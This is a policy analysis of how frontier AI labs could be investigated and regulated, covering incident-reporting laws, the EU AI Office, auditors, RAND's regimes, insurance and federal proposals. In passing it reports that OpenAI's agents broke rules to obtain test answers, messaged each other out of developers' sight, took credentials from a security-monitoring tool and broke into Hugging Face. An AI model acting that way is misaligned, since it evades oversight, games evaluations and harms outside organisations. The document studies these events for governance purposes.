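When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on reporting AI incidents, but it was not clear that any of them covered the break-in. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. All three laws define a "critical safety incident" by the same four categories, three of which require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

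One of those categories is theft of model weights, but only if it results in injury or death. If a foreign intelligence service copied a lab's best model and no one was hurt, the lab might not have to file an incident report with these states.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer. To qualify, the model must use deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach clearly met all of these conditions:

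- The agents broke rules to get test answers, but they may simply have used every available means, and nobody had shown that they tried to hide it.
- The breach happened during a test of hacking ability, but OpenAI hadn't designed that test to see whether agents would attack a real company.
- The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, so its connection to a future catastrophe was weak.

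They wrote in July, before OpenAI had published most of what it knew. The later disclosures strengthen the case on deception, since agents had been exchanging messages where their developers weren't looking and had obtained credentials from OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The condition about catastrophe is still hard to meet. Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers* explains that a catastrophe under the law would have to kill or badly hurt over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion.

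The deeper problem is that a company has to report an incident only once it knows how serious it was, although reports are meant to help officials find that out. Arnold and Llerena argue that the laws should instead cover events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in hacking or biology, or that show a failure of safety or security. Such laws would have covered the OpenAI and Anthropic breaches, and would cover a theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt.

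Investigators would learn little even from a report that the states required. The laws require little more than the date and a short summary. A lab does not have to say how it noticed the breach, whether it had seen earlier warnings, or when it intends to restart its tests. Those were the most important facts about OpenAI's conduct in June and July, and the public learned them mainly because OpenAI chose to publish them. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have investigative powers for this reason, and they note that voluntary reporting exposes more open companies to more scrutiny than secretive ones.

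A reporting deadline also starts only when a lab learns of the incident. Anthropic didn't find its April incident until July, so neither a 15-day nor a 72-hour rule would have produced a report before then. A lab that seldom reviews its test records will find few incidents to report, so a reporting duty works best if labs must also review those records regularly.

Some states also limit how widely they can share what labs tell them about using their own models internally. Arnold and Llerena think this makes little sense, because states often lack the expertise and authority to deal with national security threats, and a warning has little value if it stays with officials who can't act on it.

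These gaps support Thallam's case for a federal reporting duty. If he is right that the summer's failures had familiar causes, reports should be especially useful because other labs can quickly check for the same faults. Irregular's customers shared the same faulty test scenario, so one early report could have warned the others. Anthropic searched its old records only after OpenAI went public, and a federal duty would make such warnings depend less on a rival's willingness to disclose.

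A federal system could build on a 2022 law that provides for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, to report serious cyber incidents to the government within 72 hours. That law covers attacks that a company suffers, so it fits Hugging Face's position better than OpenAI's. The Super Intelligence Force is planning a reporting system for labs that should cover breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). This list is much wider than the states', but no law yet requires labs to report anything to the Force.

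OpenAI says it supports compulsory national rules that include incident reporting and independent assessment, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. These rules would also bind its competitors, so they would put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage than promising to report incidents on its own.

### Europe's regulator and Britain's testers

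The European Commission, through its AI Office, has the broadest powers over the labs. Under the AI Act, it presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce those risks, adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

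Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and other information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require a developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were already on sale in the EU before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

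A voluntary code of practice fills in the details of the Act, and companies can follow it to show that they comply. Signatories should report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days of learning of it. They should also protect their models at least against insiders and non-state attackers, a standard close to RAND's third security level. The code therefore calls for reports of thefts that American states would ignore unless somebody was hurt.

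Even so, the Act would not automatically produce a systemic-failure evaluation. The Commission's powers are for checking whether a developer complied, so it could find a lab's protection inadequate without learning whether managers had sacrificed it to meet a release date, though it could request the records that would show this. The Act's duties also concern models on the EU market, so a lab could dispute how far they apply to tests of a prototype it never intends to release. OpenAI's agents in July ran on a released model as well as a prototype, and the company reported the breach to European regulators.

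The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models but does not regulate companies. It relies on labs for access, and it can't fine them or block a release. Its main strengths are its technical staff and a budget about eight times CAISSI's. It has also been more open than any lab about its own failure in July. AISI could give investigators expert advice, but it would need new powers from Parliament to examine a lab that refused to cooperate.

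The table compares the main bodies' powers as they stood in early December 2026.

| Body | What it may see | What it may demand | What it may publish | What it may stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI and the NSA | Models that labs agree to share | Nothing | CAISSI could publish its reports but has stopped; the NSA's tests are classified | Nothing |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Whatever the lab's contract allows | Whatever the lab's contract allows | Whatever the lab's contract allows | Nothing; they report to the lab's board |
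| Congressional committees | Company documents and witnesses | Both, by subpoena | Most of what they find | Nothing, unless Congress passes a law |
| California | Safety frameworks, incident reports and summaries of internal risks | The same, backed by fines | Yearly summaries of incidents without company names | Nothing |
| EU AI Office | Company documents and models | Both, backed by fines | Findings, without trade secrets | Sales of a model in the EU |
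| AISI | Models that labs agree to share | Nothing | Its own research | Nothing |

### Private auditors or government staff?

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote AB 1405, argued that the industry can't "simply grade its own homework", CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports. A private auditor hired by the lab only partly solves this problem. The accord has six signatories, so if one firm audited them all for equal fees, losing one client would cost it a sixth of that income. A large accounting firm with thousands of clients can more easily risk offending one. An auditor who reported that managers had overruled the security team might struggle to find another client.

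The review of the Hugging Face breach shows how a lab can limit outside reviewers without interfering with their conclusions. METR and Redwood Research have a reputation for independence, but OpenAI's limits on their review allowed them to judge only the agents' behavior and not the company's. California's rules on financial interests wouldn't solve that problem, since an auditor with no conflicts of interest can still be given too narrow an assignment.

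Government staff don't depend on a lab's fees, but they can depend on politicians. CAISSI lost a director within days, its reports are no longer public, and the White House now has more influence over it. Burns had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job, and his removal may deter other experts from doing the same. AB 1405's rule seems a better way to handle former lab employees, because it keeps them away from their old work for a year but lets them use their skills elsewhere.

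Expertise is the hardest thing for a government to acquire. An investigator needs to understand how labs run thousands of agents and what a normal alert log looks like, and most people who know this work at the labs. Arnold and Llerena expect governments to need some help from outside auditors, and think these auditors would be well placed to gather facts after a breach like Hugging Face's. But the shortage of experts also limits private firms. The accord gives six companies until the end of December to hire an auditor, and independent testers were already complaining that they had too little time and computing power.

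Government staff are better placed than private auditors to protect secrets in some respects. They can hold the security clearances needed to study an attack by a foreign state, and they don't sell advice to other labs. A private auditor who works for OpenAI one month and Anthropic the next could accidentally carry research secrets between them. However, anyone given access to a model adds another place from which a thief might steal it, and governments are not reliably secure either. In 2023, Chinese-linked hackers used a Microsoft key to read the email of the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI. AI agents also attacked real organisations while AISI was testing how dangerous the agents were.

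Private auditors are probably good enough for checking whether routine controls work, if someone other than the lab sets the scope and inspects the auditors' work. They can visit often, and a narrow question, such as whether former employees still have access, leaves them less room to favor the lab. But an inquiry into whether managers sacrificed security to meet a release date needs records that labs would prefer to withhold, from several competing companies at once, and no private firm can compel labs to hand them over. Government investigators with legal powers could lead such an inquiry and hire specialists for the technical work, as the EU's rules already allow when the Commission evaluates a model.

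## How could findings become rules for frontier developers?

Findings about what went wrong at a lab don't by themselves oblige it to change anything. Someone has to turn them into a recommendation, write a standard precise enough for compliance to be checked, make it a legal duty and penalise labs that ignore it. The process can stall at any of these stages. The fault at Irregular, the testing firm whose unsealed environment affected three labs, is a useful example.

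| Stage | What it could look like in this case | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The labs left the checking to a supplier | A government ends the inquiry early, or investigators blame one careless employee |
| Recommendation | Check every route to the internet before each hacking test | The wording is too vague to check, or nobody comes back to ask |
| Standard | A fixed set of checks, with a record of who ran them and when | The labs write it to suit themselves, or nobody updates it |
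| Duty | A law that makes every frontier developer run the checks | Compliance stays voluntary, or lawmakers can't agree on what the law covers |
| Penalty | Fines, or a ban on hacking tests until the lab complies | Nobody verifies compliance, or the fine is too small to matter |

The step from standard to duty can take decades. The American power grid needed 40 years and two huge blackouts.

### The power grid and the chemical plants

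*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, compares the security rules of several American industries to see what might work for AI labs. In one case, a 1965 power failure in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without electricity. The government recommended voluntary reliability measures, and the industry set up a body, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to promote them.

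Some utilities didn't fully follow NERC's standards, and NERC had no legal power to make them. It lobbied for that power, and Congress granted it in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. The industry still drafts the standards, but a federal regulator now approves and enforces them.

For most of that time, the grid had standards but no way to enforce them. The labs are in a similar position, with published safety frameworks and an accord that has no penalty for breaking it. But the utilities had a stronger reason to want rules for each other, because one badly run utility can black out its neighbours. A break-in at one lab doesn't shut down another, although labs do share suppliers such as Irregular.

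The rules for chemical plants began as a precaution against theft and sabotage. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk plant. The government set 18 security goals, such as deterring theft and controlling who enters, and let each plant decide how to meet them. Inspectors from the Department of Homeland Security reviewed each plant's plan.

The scheme had two weaknesses. In 2020, government auditors found that the department hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for the plants in more than a decade. In 2023, the legal authority behind the rules expired, so the department could no longer enforce them.

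Rules may last longer when a disaster prompts them, though two cases can't prove it. The break-ins of 2026 did little known harm, so political support for new AI security rules may fade, as it did for the chemical rules. Congress could reduce that risk by passing a law with no expiry date.

### What a working regime needs

Mitch and colleagues identified four elements that every regime had in some form: institutional capacity, security requirements, verification and enforcement. Regimes with a weak element had less compliance and more security gaps.

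Institutional capacity means legal authority, money and people who understand the subject. The office that enforces the privacy rules for American health records lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had only 60, while breaches and complaints rose sharply. The programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies fell so far behind that some agencies used unapproved services. A regulator of frontier AI would have only a handful of companies to watch, so it could work with far fewer people if it could hire the right ones.

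Security requirements can be prescriptive, telling a company exactly what to do, or they can set an outcome and leave the method open. Prescriptive rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they fit some places badly. A rule that every site with dangerous chemicals must have a fence makes little sense for a laboratory on an open university campus, where better locks would do more. Outcome rules avoid this problem but require an inspector who can judge whether a company's plan is good enough. A regulator can also adjust the requirements to the level of risk.

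It seems sensible for a regulator to prescribe the basics for labs, such as a second proof of identity at login, and to set an outcome for harder problems, such as keeping a foreign intelligence service away from model weights. Official technical standards for AI security were still in preparation in 2025, when Mitch and colleagues wrote.

Trusting companies has worked worst when they check their own compliance. Health officials at first relied mainly on organisations' self-assessments. When they began auditing a sample, they found widespread failures, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Pentagon let its contractors certify their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that some didn't require a second proof of identity. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win work. Outside checks can fail too. Researchers who tested the scanning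 tools for the payment card industry's security standard found that some missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws got certificates.

Enforcement can mean a fine, the loss of a licence or contract, or bad publicity. Regulators use these powers sparingly, and usually give a company a deadline to fix the fault first. That seems right for labs as well, since a regulator that punishes every reported weakness would soon receive fewer reports.

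### RAND's four approaches

Mitch and colleagues sketched three regimes for AI developers and a fourth approach that relies on cooperation. In the strictest regime, Congress would give a unit of the Commerce Department power over all developers of high-risk models. The unit would sort developers by the computing power used in training. Those above 10²⁶ operations, also California's threshold, would have to defend against hostile states and let government hackers test their systems. All developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours, and employees could report violations confidentially.

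A developer that failed an inspection would get a deadline, such as 30 days for a critical fault. After that, fines could start at $10 million for the worst violations and rise by $5 million a day, up to a cap of perhaps 2% of annual revenue. Anthropic took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so it could afford the daily fine. The regulator could also halt training or release until the lab fixed the fault, and a lab in a race would probably fear a halt much more than a fine.

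The second approach uses the government's buying power. An AI developer would need a security authorisation before federal agencies could use its models, and could lose it for failing to fix problems. The requirements would rise with the sensitivity of the work, up to RAND's SL5 for top-secret data. Since RAND thought in 2024 that no organisation could reach SL5, nobody might qualify for the most sensitive work at first. The authorisation would still close a gap, because federal agencies can already use some frontier models through approved cloud services, and that approval doesn't extend the full set of security controls to the systems where labs develop the models.

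Under industry certification, the labs would form a consortium that sets standards, accredits outside auditors and publishes a list of certified companies. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept its rulings. The consortium could revoke the certificate of a lab that broke the rules and publish the reasons. The researchers warn that the industry-led regimes they studied still depended on powers that came from government, and AI has no equivalent yet.

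Finally, the labs could keep regulating themselves with government help, such as intelligence about attackers, test attacks by government hackers and background checks on staff.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on labs | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Heavy | A law covers every high-risk developer, and a regulator can punish violations |
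| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium | Strict for sensitive work, but a lab can turn down government business |
| Industry certification | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light | Labs help write the rules, which may be lenient to attract members |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light | Each lab chooses its own practices |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements. They couldn't find enough public data on how secure companies were under each regime to say which works best. They interviewed 17 people, relatively few of whom worked at AI labs at the time. The ratings also aren't fully consistent, since a more detailed comparison in the same study rates the burden of industry certification as moderate.

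How strict the rules should be depends on how much harm a failure could do. Mitch and colleagues think strict government rules may be justified if frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophes, and that lighter schemes may be enough if the danger is smaller. The rules should also depend on what caused the failures, because a government could adopt strict rules that address the wrong problem.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

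If investigators find that a lab's security was poor because customers couldn't see it, the obvious remedy is audits and disclosure. If every large lab has to publish the result of a comparable audit, a careful lab can prove it is careful and perhaps charge more for it. But disclosure works only if someone reads the results and can respond, so it does little for outsiders who aren't customers.

If managers refused a security measure because a rival would have pulled ahead, publishing the refusal wouldn't remove the competitive pressure behind it. That calls for a rule that binds every lab, as the electric grid's rules bind every large utility. A voluntary certificate is a weak remedy because the lab most tempted to hurry is also the most likely not to seek one. Labs also need to believe that their rivals are obeying the rule, so inspections partly benefit the labs themselves.

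The remedy for harm to outsiders is liability, a legal duty to compensate victims, which would turn their losses into the lab's own. In the earlier worked example, full liability was enough to make both labs run the security programme while racing. In practice, though, a victim has to notice the harm, trace it to the lab and win in court. The organisations that Anthropic reached after its incidents had not noticed the harm.

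### Could insurers do some of the regulating?

Some economists and lawyers hope that private insurers could police the labs. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) sets out when that is likely to succeed. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the answer, though the company didn't fund the research.

Insurance can weaken a lab's incentive to reduce risk, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose better test environments would cut the damages a lab expects to pay each year from $100 million to $40 million. An uninsured lab would save $60 million a year by building them, but a fully insured lab would save nothing unless its insurer noticed the improvement and lowered the premium. Even perfect pricing would only restore the incentive that liability had already created, so an insurer has to do more than price risk well to make a lab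 safer than it would be without insurance.

An insurer can refuse to cover a lab that lacks certain protections, inspect the lab regularly or pay for safety research. The specialist insurer for American nuclear plants employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and uses the results to set premiums. Car insurers jointly fund an institute that publishes crash ratings. An insurer also has no stake in which of its clients wins the race, so it has no reason to trade caution for speed.

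Insurance can also help when a company couldn't pay for the damage it caused. Such a company has less to lose from a disaster than its victims do, but a premium would make it pay for the risk in advance. In 2025, Trout estimated that a $20 billion claim could bankrupt several AI start-ups, but he was unsure whether it could bankrupt OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic has since disclosed more than $110 billion in cash, so this argument now applies mostly to smaller companies.

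Trout expects competition to make labs invest heavily in some kinds of safety, such as preventing frequent failures that hurt their own customers. A chatbot that invents facts annoys customers and makes businesses wary, so the lab that solves the problem gains an advantage. The patching studies similarly found that software makers hurried to fix flaws that customers could compare.

He expects the opposite for rare disasters that hurt outsiders, because precautions against them bring no reliable advantage before the next release. One of his examples, written before the 2026 incidents, is a model under test that copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The 2026 break-ins were of this kind but did much less damage than the $100 million he uses to define a catastrophe.

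His evidence that labs neglect such risks is suggestive at best, because none of it shows what the labs would have spent without rivals. He cites press reports of rushed tests, OpenAI's decision to disband a team that worked on controlling future AI, and a survey in which about 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority.

Trout proposes compulsory insurance for only the few developers at the frontier. Each would need around $2 billion or more of cover for specific catastrophes, and couldn't buy it from an insurer it owned. After talking to insurers, he expects few to sell more than about $500 million of such cover. He therefore wants governments to encourage the labs to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, as nuclear operators did. If the labs refused, the government could force insurers to provide the cover jointly. Each lab in a mutual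 would help pay for the others' disasters, so it would have a financial reason to object to their carelessness.

He contrasts this with a broad scheme that required perhaps $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. The largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries, and other insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, so the scheme would cost money and change very little.

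Even the better version has serious limits. Insurers cope reasonably well with known dangers they can't measure precisely, but badly with dangers they haven't imagined, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. An AI doing something nobody expected could easily be one of these unimagined dangers. Insurance is also poorly suited to stolen weights. If a foreign state stole a model and used it in an attack years later, victims would struggle to prove that the lab was responsible, and existing policies almost always exclude acts resembling war.

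Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it was careless, and courts often judge that by comparing it with the rest of its industry. A single insurer for all the labs might therefore prefer industry standards to stay low. Trout favours strict liability, under which a lab pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

In early June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reviews it clause by clause. OpenAI wants Congress to make the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws national, and then stop states from regulating the same risks. Large labs would have to protect unreleased model weights, pay for an annual outside audit and report serious incidents. The federal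 testing centre, now called CAISSI, would evaluate the most capable models before release, once it had the staff.

The centre could recommend changes but couldn't block a release, and a lab could go ahead without penalty if the centre missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind the labs only as far as the centre's capacity allowed. If the centre could finish ten evaluations a year on time and the labs released 25 models, 15 would go out without a completed evaluation, and that number would grow as the labs sped up.

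Khan suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission. A lab might fairly object to being held up by the government's slowness, and she accepts that there is a case for not letting a single official block a company's product. More money would help both sides. A draft bill in the House implies about $100 million a year for the centre, ten times its reported budget, but Khan thinks the shortage of experts would be a bigger problem than the cost of computing.

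She also warns that Congress could cancel the state laws in a day, while the methods, definitions and auditors that OpenAI's plan relies on could take years to develop. In the meantime, labs might not be accountable to anyone. For example, four years after the 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the government still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement was working.

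Eight days after OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic published a stricter one. It compares AI to aviation and would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. The plan would therefore bind even labs that disagreed with the testers, but it would still need testers who could keep up.

A check before release would have come too late for the failures of 2026, which happened while labs were still testing their models. OpenAI's blueprint partly addresses this by also calling for regular outside assessments of model security, internal monitoring and models used only inside a lab. But its reporting duty covers incidents "involving deployed models", so a lab could argue that a breakout by an unreleased prototype didn't count.

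### The Senate's duty of care

In September 2026, a bipartisan group of senators was negotiating a federal AI safety bill. The group included the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Gold (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that the senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week.

The draft would create a "duty of care" requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reports that the negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. States would lose the power to enforce some of their own AI laws. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing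 catastrophe* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products.

That power to demand proof could be very useful to investigators, because a lab would have to show why it thought its precautions were enough, and officials could ask to see the security requests that managers had refused. Reuters couldn't establish what would count as "reasonable". If courts compared each lab with its rivals, a race in which every lab neglected security could make neglect the legal norm. But courts can find a common practice negligent. In a 1932 American case, judges held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although most other tugs had none either.

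The duty might also not cover the failures that prompted the debate. The negotiators had in mind catastrophes such as someone using AI to design a nuclear or biological weapon, and a break-in at another company is far less serious. The courts would have to decide whether a lab that let its agents escape had failed to guard against a catastrophe.

The bill's prospects were poor from the start. Congress had few working days left before the November elections, and President Trump suggested he wouldn't sign new rules because existing powers were enough. On 7 October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic risks, and a House Democrat proposed making it easier for victims to sue AI developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The separate proposals suggest the parties hadn't yet agreed on a text,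 and no federal law of this kind seems to have been in force by early December.

### Objections and replies

Rules can take a larger share of revenue from small companies than from large ones. A $2 million audit would take 10% of the revenue of a company earning $20 million a year, but only 0.01% at one earning $20 billion. American defence contractors with fewer than 50 employees already say that security rules keep them out of government work. The usual solution is to apply strict rules only above a high threshold, as California does, but a threshold set too low would still cover small companies. RAND's illustrative scheme would require a yearly audit for a model trained with more than 10²³ operations, which would include a start-up using as much computation as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. A company that grows past the threshold also faces the whole cost at once, unless the duties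 increase gradually or the government helps to pay.

Some rules would not work for developers who publish their model weights for anyone to download. Requiring them to guard weights they have already released makes no sense, and they can't report most incidents because they can't see how other people use the model. But their agents can break out of a test before release as easily as anyone else's, so the rules on test environments could apply to them unchanged.

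Labs could also end up writing the rules themselves, since a regulator will need their expertise. Khan points out that a company can gain more by shaping the definition of danger than by shaping the law, because the law relies on that definition. The electric grid is evidence of the risk. Government auditors found in 2019 that the industry's cybersecurity standards didn't fully cover leading official guidance, even though a federal regulator had approved them. Khan would let labs contribute, but the public body would make the final decision, publish its methods and ask independent experts to check them. Mitch and colleagues add that companies may obey rules more willingly if they helped to write them, which is a good reason to consult the labs but not to let them approve the result.

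Critics of compliance regimes also say that companies learn to fill in forms instead of improving security. The health and defence cases support this criticism, since many organisations reported that they were compliant when they weren't. But audits exposed the problem in both cases, so the main fault was trusting the paperwork. A mock attack by government hackers is harder to pass with paperwork alone, because it tests whether they can reach the model weights. Khan notes that an audit can be too narrow if it tests only whether a lab followed its own framework. An auditor should also be able to report that the framework itself is weak.

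A regulator can require a lab to have several independent barriers and to stop a test when an alarm goes off. Such rules are unlikely to solve the problem, and engineers might object that they don't address its real cause. No fine will teach anyone how to build a model that doesn't attack strangers' computers, and a rule about sealed environments won't stop an agent that finds an unknown flaw. However, rules can also help fund some of the missing research. Trout argues that competing labs underinvest in it because rivals can copy the results, and that a single insurer covering all of them would have more reason to pay for it.

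The objection with the most political weight is that strict rules would help China. Mitch and colleagues accept that strict rules could do so if Chinese developers faced weaker ones. But Thune told reporters that Congress could guard against the gravest threats without harming America's position in the race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) gives two reasons to agree with Thune. He argues that a lead in AI doesn't last, since the gap in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and that clear rules often help companies innovate.

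Neither argument settles the matter. A small gap makes a lead less valuable, but it also means a few months' delay could lose it. Much of the research on rules and innovation concerns environmental regulation, and car makers weren't competing for a single enormous prize. Aschenbrenner has a better reply for digital security, which is that a country gains no lead from secrets its rival has stolen. Even a government that cares only about beating China should therefore want the weights and research secrets well guarded. It could begin with the measures that don't slow research, and save the others for the models a foreign state would most want to steal.
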